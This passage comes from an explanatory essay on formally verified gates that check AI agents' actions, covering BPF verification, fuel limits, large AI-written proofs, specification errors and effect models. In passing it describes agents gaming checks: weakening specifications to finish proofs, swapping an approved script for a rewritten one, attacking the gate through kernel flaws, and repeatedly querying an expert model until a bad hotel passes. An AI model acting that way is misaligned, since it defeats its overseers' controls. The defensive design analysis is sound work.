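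Several groups have tried to prove parts of the verifier correct. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) covers Agni, a tool that turns the range calculations into formulas so a solver can test whether the computed range always contains the true value. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) covers the rule for working out which bits are known after a multiplication. Earlier machine-checked proofs for addition and subtraction worked only up to a fixed number of bits, and researchers covered larger numbers with proofs on paper. The new multiplication rule, proved correct in Rocq, went into Linux 6.18.

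A proof checker added to the kernel can itself have bugs. Cai and colleagues found 13 while formalizing the eBPF Certificate Framework's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. For some proof steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the proof's supplier had written. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check.

The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts only valid refutations and uses memory safely. It also limits its time and memory use with a counter for each, which it sets in proportion to the size of its input. It checks proofs 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces. The Lean proof doesn't cover the verifier that forms the statement, the tool that prints the C code, or the compiler.

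A perfect verifier would still accept programs with bugs outside its specification. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug that the verifier lets through. In one real program, a copy operation exposed about 4 kilobytes of neighboring kernel memory to user software for each file name. The verifier could check that the destination had room for the copy, but not where the file name ended.

### Total languages and WebAssembly

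In a total language, every program finishes. Typically, a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, such as a list without its first element, so the length of the list serves as a termination measure. Lean requires this kind of recursion, or another proof of termination, for recursive functions whose definitions are used in proofs.

The restriction excludes some programs that do finish. For example, a total language cannot express its own interpreter. If it had a program *E*(*p*, *x*) that returned the whole number that program number *p* computes on input *x*, it would also contain *D*(*x*) = *E*(*x*, *x*) + 1. If *D* is program number *d*, then *D*(*d*) = *E*(*d*, *d*) + 1 = *D*(*d*) + 1, which is impossible.

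A total language also doesn't make safety decidable, because even though every program halts, its input can have any length. The gate still needs an invariant or some other proof before it can accept a program that must never delete a certain file.

WebAssembly, a compact instruction format for untrusted code in browsers and on servers, restricts programs much less. Before the code runs, a validator checks in a single pass that each instruction receives values of the right type, that jumps lead only to marked places in the same function, and that every function the code names exists. The validator allows endless loops and arbitrary memory addresses, so it finishes quickly and accepts practically everything a correct compiler produces. Because addresses are unrestricted, memory accesses have to be checked while the program runs. As LWN reports, Starovoitov contrasts this with BPF, which needs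 "practically no run-time checks" because the verifier has already analyzed the program.

### Stopping a program at a limit

A run-time check tests only the current run. To keep a program from reading past the end of an 800-byte buffer, the runtime compares each position with 800 and stops the program if the position is too large. Meijer notes that Java and .NET do this for array positions, even though they check much else before the program starts.

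Run-time checks can also let a verifier accept programs that it would reject on static checks alone. The eBPF Foundation describes ePass, which inserts checks into a BPF program and then resubmits the modified program to the verifier. According to Alden, Starovoitov wants the verifier to rely on run-time checks where necessary, so that normal Rust programs pass without trouble. As of October, Starovoitov (2026) still thought this required a more fundamental rewrite of the verifier (*Rust-BPF updates*).

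Fuel applies the same idea to running time. The runtime gives a program a budget of *f* units, subtracts one for each instruction, and stops the program when none are left. Every program therefore stops within *f* instructions, and the gate can enforce this limit without deciding whether the program would have finished on its own, which is undecidable in general. The limit also cuts off programs that would have finished a little later.

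The Ethereum blockchain calls its fuel gas. Each operation has a price in gas, and whoever requests a computation pays for it. The Linux kernel has an instruction called may_goto that programmers can put in a loop. It makes the program leave the loop when a hidden counter runs out. The program then continues after the loop, so the programmer has to allow for an unfinished result. If the loop was searching a list of blocked addresses, for instance, an early exit must not count as "address not found".

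A time-out uses a clock instead of counting instructions as fuel does, so it also limits time spent waiting for a slow server. But the same program may finish on a fast machine and time out on a busy one. Run-time protection can also be hard to build. Rex, a system for kernel extensions in Rust, first used it to deal with crashes and endless runs. Gattani (2026), in *Slaying the BPF Verifier*, reports considerable design and performance overhead from this approach, and presents a version that rules out crashes when the program is compiled.

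A forced stop can leave a task half done. If the invoice script runs out of fuel after ten of 25 payments, 15 suppliers remain unpaid. If it stops between sending a payment and recording it, it may pay the same invoice twice when it restarts.

Stopping the script partway through a pass of the loop can break a proved limit. The invariant *s* + *r* = 500 holds at the top of the loop, but it fails after the script has increased *s* and before it has reduced *r*. Suppose the script stops at that point after a first payment of 50 dollars, and someone later resumes it from the saved values at the next invoice. It still has *r* = 500, so it can pay out 550 dollars in total. The runtime can prevent this by stopping the script only at the top of the loop, or by saving either both changes or neither.

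Ethereum undoes all of a computation's changes to the blockchain if the gas runs out, though the sender still pays for the gas. A database can do the same for its own records, but nobody can undo a bank transfer that way. The script can instead give each payment a unique number that the bank uses to ignore repeats, so that restarting the script doesn't send the same payment twice.

| Method | Inputs covered | Programs refused | Work required |
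|---|---|---|---|
| Loop invariants and termination measures | All | Any for which nobody finds a proof | Finding the invariants and measures; checking them is usually quick |
| Bounded model checking | Those that lead to at most *k* passes; all inputs if no run can go further | Any with a violation within *k* passes; for a full guarantee, also any that might run longer | Solver time, which can grow very quickly with *k* |
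| Restricted language | All | Any the language can't express or its checker can't follow, including safe ones | Building the checker once; rewriting programs to fit it |
| Run-time checks and fuel | All, for violations that the runtime can stop in time | None in advance, but some stop before they finish | Little or no proof; a cost on every run, and recovery after a stop |

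## What it costs to prove real software

The invariant for the invoice script fits on one line, and a solver can check it almost instantly. A compression library or an operating system has thousands of loops, along with pointers and data structures that refer to each other, and a proof has to cover all of them. Programmers have known in principle how to write such proofs since Hoare's 1969 paper, but they rarely did because writing the proofs took far more work than writing the programs.

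### Before language models wrote proofs

The usual example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal operating-system kernel that keeps programs out of each other's memory. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

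*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in Rocq, among the first major successes in verifying large software. A proof about C source code doesn't show that the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert's proof covers that translation for every program it compiles, but like seL4's, it took specialists years.

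Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proving their absence, partly because users suffer from the bugs and developers pay for the proofs. So companies tested their programs instead.

Much smaller proofs also took a lot of work. In July 2025 the blockchain developer Category proved that any transaction its network accepts can pay its fees, a property similar to the spending limit. The proof covered only a model of the system and took four person-weeks by hand. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimates that agents could now do more than 95% of that work automatically.

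### From fuzz test to theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported a much larger result, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The specifications came from fuzz tests.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Somebody first has to write a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses for open-source projects continuously. A harness already contains most of a specification, since it fixes which functions run, in what order, and what counts as a failure. A fuzzer establishes only that the inputs it tried cause no failure. The theorem makes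 the same claim about all of them:

for every byte string *x* shorter than 64 MB, the harness run on *x* exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. For example, a harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and abort if the output doesn't match the original input. The theorem then implies that the library never loses data. Without such an assertion, the output can be anything, so an XML parser that returned an empty document for every input would pass.

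Fuzz tests are a sensible source of specifications because people wrote them earlier and for another purpose. A model that writes its own specification can produce a trivially true one, as happened in one of Moon and Varshney's runs.

Claude proved 239 of these statements. The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs for that binary average about 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 project's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the labor saved, because machine-written proofs about single instructions are wordier than proofs that experts write about C.

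Most of the cost is now tokens. If a line of Rocq averages ten tokens, the finished proofs alone contain about 1.8 billion. The total used must be several times larger, since agents also read code and error messages and throw away failed attempts. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the amount Claude wrote for the project at a billion lines, which may include discarded attempts.

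OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. A fuzzer finds a bug only if it produces an input that triggers it, which is very unlikely if, for example, the bug needs one particular value of a 32-bit length field. A prover can't complete the proof until the code handles every value, including that one.

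Each theorem covers a program compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory in a model of Linux. The library must be statically linked, with the code it depends on included in the same file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically. The compiler produces different instructions for those processors, so the theorems don't carry over, although everyone benefits from the repairs to the source code.

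A major advantage of verifying the compiled binary is that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. If the compiler mistranslates a line of C, the proof has to cover the mistranslated instructions. CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, also removes the need to trust an unverified compiler, but only for programs compiled with it.

### Why inputs under 64 MB still need a proof

Even with the input limited to 64 MB, the proofs cover far more inputs than testing could. An input of that size has 67,108,864 bytes, or about 537 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power 537 million possible inputs, a number with some 162 million digits. A billion computers that had each run a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have covered only the inputs of up to 14 bytes.

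Bounded model checking would not get much further, because a loop that visits every byte of a 64 MB input can run 67 million times. The proof needs a loop invariant, as it did for the invoice script. With that invariant, the proof is no harder for a 64 MB input than for a 64-byte one.

A proof may still need the limit to rule out arithmetic overflow. Suppose a parser reserves 40 bytes of memory for each byte of input and calculates the total in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 on reaching 4,294,967,296. For inputs under 64 MB, the total is at most 2,684,354,520, so the calculation is correct. For an input of 107,374,183 bytes, the true total is 4,294,967,320, but the program records 24, reserves that many bytes and writes far beyond them. The proof needs the limit to show that the total is calculated correctly, but the rest of the argument may not depend on it.

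A gate can ensure that this premise holds by checking the file's size before the agent calls the parser and rejecting files larger than 64 MB.

### An x86 program and Signal's protocol

A week after Anthropic, the security firm Zellic published a proof for x86, the kind of processor found in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes it as the first published proof to cover a Linux process running a statically linked x86 program from start to exit, including glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

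Leip gives an idea of how much harder this is. Before a program's own code runs, glibc chooses versions of its routines to suit the processor. The version it chose here for comparing two strings has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps, when compiled for RISC-V.

The x86 theorem is correspondingly narrow. It assumes a specific processor, a kernel that always grants the program's requests for memory, and no outside interference. It allows the program to crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, but guarantees that every run that gets past this stage ends in the specified way. The project began only in mid-September, so the result is better evidence of how fast the work is progressing than of which x86 programs anyone can prove today.

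Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved several security properties that are harder to prove than the absence of crashes. The proofs cover the ARM machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol for the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to decrypt earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secret again after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

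People guided one agent in writing the specifications. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification. The finished proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure for the proofs of over three million lines.

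EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the result covers a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. The result still includes secrecy guarantees, which a monitor could not provide because it observes only the current run.

Verified Garbage (2026) is a cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly language. Its Lean proofs establish that each routine computes what the algorithm's specification requires. They go further by also establishing that the routine runs in constant time, so its duration reveals nothing about the key. This closes one of the covert channels that worried Lampson. The library runs on six instruction sets, and each routine needs a separate proof for each one.

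### Concurrency and operating systems

Anthropic's and Zellic's theorems are all about single threads. When two processor cores share memory, a proof must also cover every order in which their steps can interleave. If each core takes ten steps, there are 184,756 possible orders.

Concurrent separation logic, a method for proving concurrent programs correct, avoids listing the orders in which threads can run by tracking which thread owns which data. For example, the gate with a daily limit of 100 dollars must not check two simultaneous requests against the same old total. In the logic, the total belongs to a lock, and a thread may read or change it only while holding that lock. A thread's proof can assume that the total is at most 100 dollars when the thread takes the lock, but must show that this still holds when the thread releases it. Each thread then has its own proof, which doesn't mention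 the other threads.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used this logic and Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). xv6 runs on several cores, switches between processes in the middle of kernel code, and has a file system that must survive power failures. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days, including the design of the framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. At seL4's rate of half a day per line of kernel code, it would have taken about 15 person-years.

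Their theorem implies that no program a user runs can corrupt the kernel's memory. An agent with a shell therefore can't take over the gate through a kernel flaw like Copy Fail, provided the hardware behaves as modeled.

The proof does not cover everything a gate might need from a kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved liveness, so the kernel might stop responding, and they have not proved noninterference, so secrets might leak from one process to another. They also did a lot of the work themselves, designing the framework and its layers and writing the agents' prompts, which totaled about three times the length of the paper.

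xv6 is also tiny. Linux has more than 30 million lines, and at xv6's ratio of about 240 lines of proof per line of code it would need over 7 billion, forty times as many as Anthropic's 123 libraries. Much of that code consists of drivers that any one machine never uses, so the real task would be smaller, but whoever deploys a gate would do better to run it on a small kernel that somebody has proved than to wait for a proof of Linux.

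### Large programs and distributed systems

CPython, the program that runs most Python code, is an intermediate case with hundreds of thousands of lines of C. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A second agent reviewed each function. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, 16% of the total, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

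These theorems are about the copies, so a theorem may be false of the real program if its copy differs from the C code on an input nobody tested. This guarantee is weaker than a proof about the binary, but it addresses a problem that fuzz tests avoid, which is that Python has no precise written definition. Someone has to define correct behavior before anyone can prove that an interpreter is correct. Anthropic faced the same problem with a verified interpreter for a subset of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results matched CPython's on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, leaving up to about 850 that did not match.

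It is easier to prove that a program computes the right result (functional correctness) when a standard already defines that result. Claude could prove the Linux kernel's zlib code against RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format, but most business software has no such standard.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that a tool automatically generated 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed a check for certain kinds of undefined behavior, where the language allows a program to do anything. Only 989 functions have been verified against a contract stating what they should do. Concurrency and generic functions, which work on many types of data, remain open problems.

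Distributed systems are even harder to prove correct, because machines fail separately and messages between them can arrive late, arrive twice or get lost. In 2015 Microsoft researchers on the IronFleet project proved a replicated data store correct, including that it keeps making progress, but they wrote the store with proof in mind. Signal's protocol is a very small distributed system, with two phones and a network that an attacker may control. None of these results comes close to covering a cloud service with hundreds of interacting programs, of the kind that agents now administer.

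A further obstacle is that using a proof assistant to turn code and specifications into statements to prove "has not scaled so far", according to slides from June (Lean, 2026), and Adam Chlipala's group had found the same in Rocq. The results from October and November show that enough machine labor can overcome this for binaries of tens of thousands of instructions. They don't show that the labor grows in proportion to program size, and it could easily grow faster.

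### Proof repair

A proof covers one version of a program, and most programs change every few weeks. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) lists proof repair among the subjects that designers of such a language should know.

The invoice script shows why repair takes judgement. Suppose the bank introduces a fee of 2 dollars per payment. A programmer adds the fee to the total *s* but forgets to subtract it from the remaining budget *r*. The invariant *s* + *r* = 500 now fails after the first payment. In this case somebody has to repair the program, because it could pay 500 invoices of 1 dollar each and spend 1,500 dollars.

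Suppose the programmer instead removes *r* and tests *s* + *a*[*i*] ≤ 500 directly. The script is still safe, but the old invariant mentions a variable that no longer exists, so the proof fails again. This time the proof needs the repair, and *s* ≤ 500 works as the new invariant. An agent that makes the repair must not change the specification, because raising the limit to 1,500 would also make the first proof succeed.

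Proofs about binaries are more fragile than proofs about source code. A new compiler version may keep a value in a different register or move a function to a different address. Every part of the proof that refers to that register or address has to change, even if nobody has edited the C code. Verifying the binary removes the compiler from the trusted base, but developers may need a new proof whenever they update the compiler.

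Automatic tools make some of this routine. The Rust project uses four verification tools in continuous integration, the checks that run whenever a developer proposes a change, so developers find out immediately if a change breaks a proof. Andrews and Zhang recheck every Lean proof on every build, but this covers only the Lean copies of the C code. When the C code changes, an agent has to update the copy and repeat the tests.

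If agents can write proofs cheaply enough, developers may produce a new proof for each release instead of repairing the old one. The results so far only give the cost of a first proof, though, and a gate's owner needs to know how much the proof for each update will cost and how long it will take. When a serious flaw is found in a library, the owner can install the corrected version at once without a proof, or keep the old version until the new proof is ready. The old proof may not protect against the flaw, which may lie outside what the proof covers. A reasonable compromise is to install the corrected version immediately in a sandbox with few permissions, and restore the normal permissions once the proof is ready.

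### Proof in advance and proof on demand

Kaashoek and Zeldovich could take 102 days because nobody was waiting for xv6 to start. An agent that wants to run a script needs an answer in seconds or, at most, minutes. The parts of a gate differ in how long their proofs can take:

| Part | What the proof must establish | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, gate program and the kernel below them | The checker accepts only valid proofs; the gate follows its policy; no program can corrupt the kernel | Before deployment, and again for each update |
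| Tools and libraries that the agent may call | No permitted input makes the tool crash or run an attacker's code | Before the tool joins the approved list |
| A change of policy | The new policy allows nothing that the old one refused | Before the change takes effect |
| One typed call | This payment or booking keeps the constraint | Within seconds |
| A script that the agent has just written | No run of the script breaks the policy | Before the script starts |

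The new, cheap proofs help a lot with the top two rows. Solvers already handle policy changes if the policy language is restricted enough, and a typed call usually needs only a little arithmetic. The 2026 results are much less useful for the last row.

The proof for a binary the size of the one in Anthropic's study is 600,000 lines long. A model that produces 100 tokens, or about ten lines, per second would need almost 17 hours to write it, even if it never made a mistake. Many agents working in parallel could cut this time considerably. Necula and Lee could prove packet filters within seconds, but those filters were tiny and had no loops.

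Proving library functions in advance can reduce what must be proved when the agent submits a script. Suppose the script has 20 lines that call library functions, and somebody has already proved a Hoare triple for each function. The proof of the script then only has to show that each call meets the function's precondition and that the postconditions together satisfy the policy. The code inside the functions doesn't need to be checked again, however large it is. The script's own loops still need invariants, which the agent is well placed to supply because it has just written the loops.

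A gate can also reuse a proof about an entire program. After checking the proof once, the gate stores the program's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Each time the agent asks to run the program, the gate recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. This prevents the agent from getting "python3 cleanup.py" approved and then running a rewritten version of the file, as long as the gate runs the same bytes it has just hashed and has approved the Python interpreter in the same way. The gate must also check the theorem's conditions on each run, such as the 64 MB limit.

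Most of Anthropic's theorems would not justify letting the agent do anything new. A tool that deletes directories may never crash on any input and still delete the wrong directory if the agent asks it to. The proof ensures that a malicious file can't take control of the tool through a memory error. Whether the agent may delete a particular directory depends on the call, so the gate has to check that when the call arrives.

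Software development is a middle case, since hours may pass between an agent writing code and anyone running it. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, adds a proof between those two steps. The team agrees on what the code should do, the agent writes the code and a proof that the verifier Verus checks, and tests cover whatever cannot be proved. Before merging, the people on the team read a summary of the evidence instead of every line of code. Merging code is probably the first agent action for which proof on demand will become normal, because an hour's delay does little harm and a mistake may reach millions of users.

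### Optimists and doubters

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any wrong proof and the model tries again. He expected proof writing to become fully automatic within a few years, after which developers would no longer look at AI-generated code, just as they don't look at a compiler's machine code.

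The prediction about the cost of proofs has held up well. Keles, who has long argued for testing alongside proof, wrote eleven months later that AI had indeed made formal verification mainstream. But Keles also finds that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and has no great confidence in a system just because someone calls it that.

*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits an objection that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised in the 1970s. They argued that people believe a mathematical theorem because other mathematicians have read, discussed and used the proof, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. Proof checkers have largely answered this objection. Kaashoek and Zeldovich never inspected the proofs their agents wrote, and didn't need to. But the objection still applies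 to the statement being proved, which somebody has to read and discuss.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that AI-written proofs are excellent at finding bugs. They cite the head of Claude Code, who got 16 corrections to a program from a couple of short prompts. But they argue that this doesn't show that the program is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with all three, though Kleppmann, who has no such interest, also expected the difficulty to move there.

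They disagree mainly about how difficult that remaining work is. Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. This is true of Signal in relative terms, since there were about 250 lines of proof for each line that people had to trust. But those 26,000 trusted lines are still three times as long as all of seL4's C code. Other programs can reuse the part that describes the ARM processor, which will reduce the work, but each will need its own definition of what it should guarantee.

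## What a checked proof says about the world

Making proofs easier to produce does not make the last two premises of the argument for gates more likely to hold. The effect model must still describe the world correctly, and the specification must still express what its writers meant. If either premise fails, a gate can check a valid proof and then let an agent delete the wrong files.

In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent's deletion tool takes a pattern, and the pattern "*.txt" matches every text file. The agent could call the tool twice, but one call with "*.txt" makes a shorter plan, so the agent deletes all the text files.

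Let *F* be the set of files before the plan runs and *F*′ the set afterwards. An obvious postcondition for the tool is that every file matching the pattern *p* is gone:

∀*f* (*f* matches *p* ⇒ *f* ∉ *F*′)

The obvious postcondition for the task is that the two files are gone:

foo.txt ∉ *F*′ ∧ bar.txt ∉ *F*′

Both names match "*.txt", so the tool's postcondition implies the task's, and the verifier accepts the plan. This is correct, because the specification does not require the other files to be preserved.

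Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what an operation leaves unchanged. The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. For the tool, the frame condition is

∀*f* (*f* does not match *p* ⇒ (*f* ∈ *F*′ ⇔ *f* ∈ *F*))

Meijer adds this condition only to the tool, which is not enough. The plan still removes foo.txt and bar.txt, and the task still requires nothing else. The task needs a frame condition of its own:

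∀*f* (*f* is neither foo.txt nor bar.txt ⇒ (*f* ∈ *F*′ ⇔ *f* ∈ *F*))

Suppose the folder also contains notes.txt. That name matches "*.txt", so the tool's postcondition implies that the file is gone, but the task's frame condition requires it to remain. The verifier now rejects the plan.

Without the tool's frame condition, the verifier can't accept the careful plan that deletes the files one at a time, because it can't rule out that the second call restores foo.txt.

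| Frame conditions | One call with "*.txt" | Two calls, one per file |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Reject |
| Tool only | Accept | Accept |
| Task only | Reject | Reject |
| Tool and task | Reject | Accept |

With no frame conditions, the verifier accepts the destructive plan and rejects the careful one.

Even the condition in the last row has gaps. *F* lists only which files exist, so a plan could empty notes.txt without deleting it and still satisfy the condition. The condition can also be too strict, because if another program saves a new file while the plan runs, *F*′ differs from *F* although the agent did nothing wrong. A usable specification has to limit what the plan changes while allowing for changes that others make.

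### How specifications go wrong

Meijer's first specification was too weak, but a specification can also be vacuous, meaning it holds only because the case it describes never occurs. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark for models that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One model translated the step but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true, and Lean accepts a proof of the false claim. Every specially trained translation model in the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and the models that were best at translating correct statements did it most.

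A policy can be vacuous in the same way. For example, a firm might want to require approval for transfers in foreign currency, but the translated rule requires it only when the currency is both dollars and euros. No transfer meets that condition, so every transfer obeys the rule, even without approval.

Syntax checks don't catch such errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose Lean translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but kept the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, language models wrote specifications for the verifier Verus. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

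The risk grows when one model writes the code, the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing the proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Using one model for all three also removes a safeguard. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explains that verified code is so reliable because a bug goes undetected only if the specification or verifier has a flaw that hides exactly that bug. This is unlikely if the two errors are independent, but a model that misunderstands the task will probably make the same mistake in both the code and the specification.

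### Testing a specification

A good way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require whatever the broken part did. In the deletion task, this would mean replacing the careful plan with one that deletes everything, which the specification without frame conditions would accept.

Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for duplicate requests in IronFleet, Microsoft's verified data store, by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so without this check the server may carry out the same request twice. If the request were a payment, the client would pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not require the server to carry out each request only once. They added a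 comment to the code to make that clear.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that makes such changes at random by altering conditions or removing statements. For three functions, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that lacked the duplicate check and still verified. They also found the gap by combining the specification with that of a simple counter and proving that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

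Moon and Varshney automated three checks for the specifications that language models wrote for PocketFlow. The specification must parse and have consistent types. Verification must fail when the pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs, since otherwise the specification is too weak. Verification must also fail when a language model inserts a plausible modelling error.

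The three checks described earlier all passed a specification whose list of tool calls was always empty. They missed this because they altered only the part of the proof about the invariant, and the empty list appeared in a statement derived from it. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list a safety rule refers to is non-empty in at least one reachable state.

When the template of safety properties fitted the workflow, hiding the code from the model that wrote the property made little difference. When the template fitted badly, the model without access to the code reused one of its fields to represent the document reads, so the resulting rule restricted something. The model with access detected the mismatch and left the field unused, so its rule restricted nothing.

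Deliberately breaking a program can reveal that its specification omits something the program does, as with IronFleet's duplicate check. If the program and the specification both omit a requirement, there is no corresponding code to break, so finding the gap takes somebody who knows what the system is for.

### Models of programs

A proof about the wrong system does not help, even if the specification is good. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the part of etcd, a widely used data store, that keeps its servers in agreement. That part uses a published protocol, Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. The formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the actual program.

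Tolmach and Klaus therefore prefer to translate code into a model mechanically. A translator can have bugs, but fixing one corrects every translation it affected, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes such a process for cryptographic code. Symbolic tools convert the Rust program to Lean, existing libraries supply the mathematical specification, and AI provers look for the proofs.

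If no such translator exists, developers can run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some errors but does not prove that the two agree.

### When safety in the model is safety outside it

A gate's effect model often describes something that nobody can translate, such as a bank's servers. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* sets out what must then be true for a proof to protect anything real. Let *s* be the state in the gate's records and *w* the actual state of the world. Write ρ(*w*, *s*) for "*s* is a valid description of *w*", C(*s*) for the contract's constraint on the records, and Safe(*w*) for the protection that the parties want. The paper requires two conditions:

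- **Fidelity:** if ρ(*w*, *s*) holds when an operation starts, it holds at every instant during the operation.
- **Adequacy:** if ρ(*w*, *s*) and C(*s*) both hold, then Safe(*w*) holds.

The checked proofs ensure that C(*s*) holds throughout the contract. If the records are valid at the start, fidelity keeps them valid through every operation. Both parts of the adequacy condition therefore hold at every instant, and so does Safe(*w*).

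In the travel contract with its 2,000-euro budget, let *b* be the recorded commitments and *c* the amount actually charged. The records are valid if *c* ≤ *b*, the constraint is *b* ≤ 2,000, and the family wants *c* ≤ 2,000. If the records are valid and the constraint holds, then *c* ≤ *b* ≤ 2,000, which proves adequacy.

Fidelity depends on the payment provider, which must never charge more than the gate recorded. Suppose the agent has committed all 2,000 euros and a hotel then charges the family's card 40 euros for the minibar. The family has paid 2,040 euros, although every proof was valid. The negative payment in the first section, which the bank ignored, was also a failure of fidelity.

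Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If a hotel confirms a room at noon and cancels at three, the record "The hotel confirmed the room at noon" is still true, while "The room is booked" has become false. The first record is easier to keep valid, but it makes adequacy harder to prove, because the family needs a bed and a past confirmation doesn't guarantee one.

If an effect model omits an outcome that can occur, the guarantee fails when that outcome occurs. Logs from real use can reveal an omission, but no amount of normal operation proves that the model is complete, especially when an agent may be searching for unusual cases.

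To limit the work, the paper proposes that developers package each tool with its effect model and the evidence for that model. A payment module can then serve many contracts. Because the gate isolates the agent, nobody has to collect the evidence again for each new agent. When a contract combines several modules, somebody still has to establish that running them together creates no new effects.

### The fixed expert

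Some clauses can't be written as formulas. For example, a family may want hotels that suit children, which nobody can define in Lean. The paper's solution is a fixed expert, a procedure that both parties choose when they sign and whose verdict counts as the truth. In the travel contract, the expert is a language model that rates hotels from photos and reviews, and a hotel needs a rating of at least 7.

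This makes the clause checkable by changing what it means. If Safe(*w*) means "the hotel suits the family", adequacy requires that every hotel rated 7 or more suits the family, which nobody can prove. If Safe(*w*) means "the chosen expert rated the hotel 7 or more", adequacy is true by definition. The proof then establishes that the agent booked no hotel without such a rating, but whether the rating reflects the quality of the rooms depends on the language model.

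The agent still can't replace the expert model, argue with it or change a rating by asking again. Both parties can test the model on hotels they know before they sign. The budget and passport clauses don't depend on the model, so a mistake by the model doesn't affect their guarantees.

But the agent chooses which questions to ask, so the expert's errors are more common than its average error rate suggests. Suppose the expert wrongly approves 2% of bad hotels, and its errors on different hotels are independent. An agent that earns commissions from 50 bad hotels can submit them all and book one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

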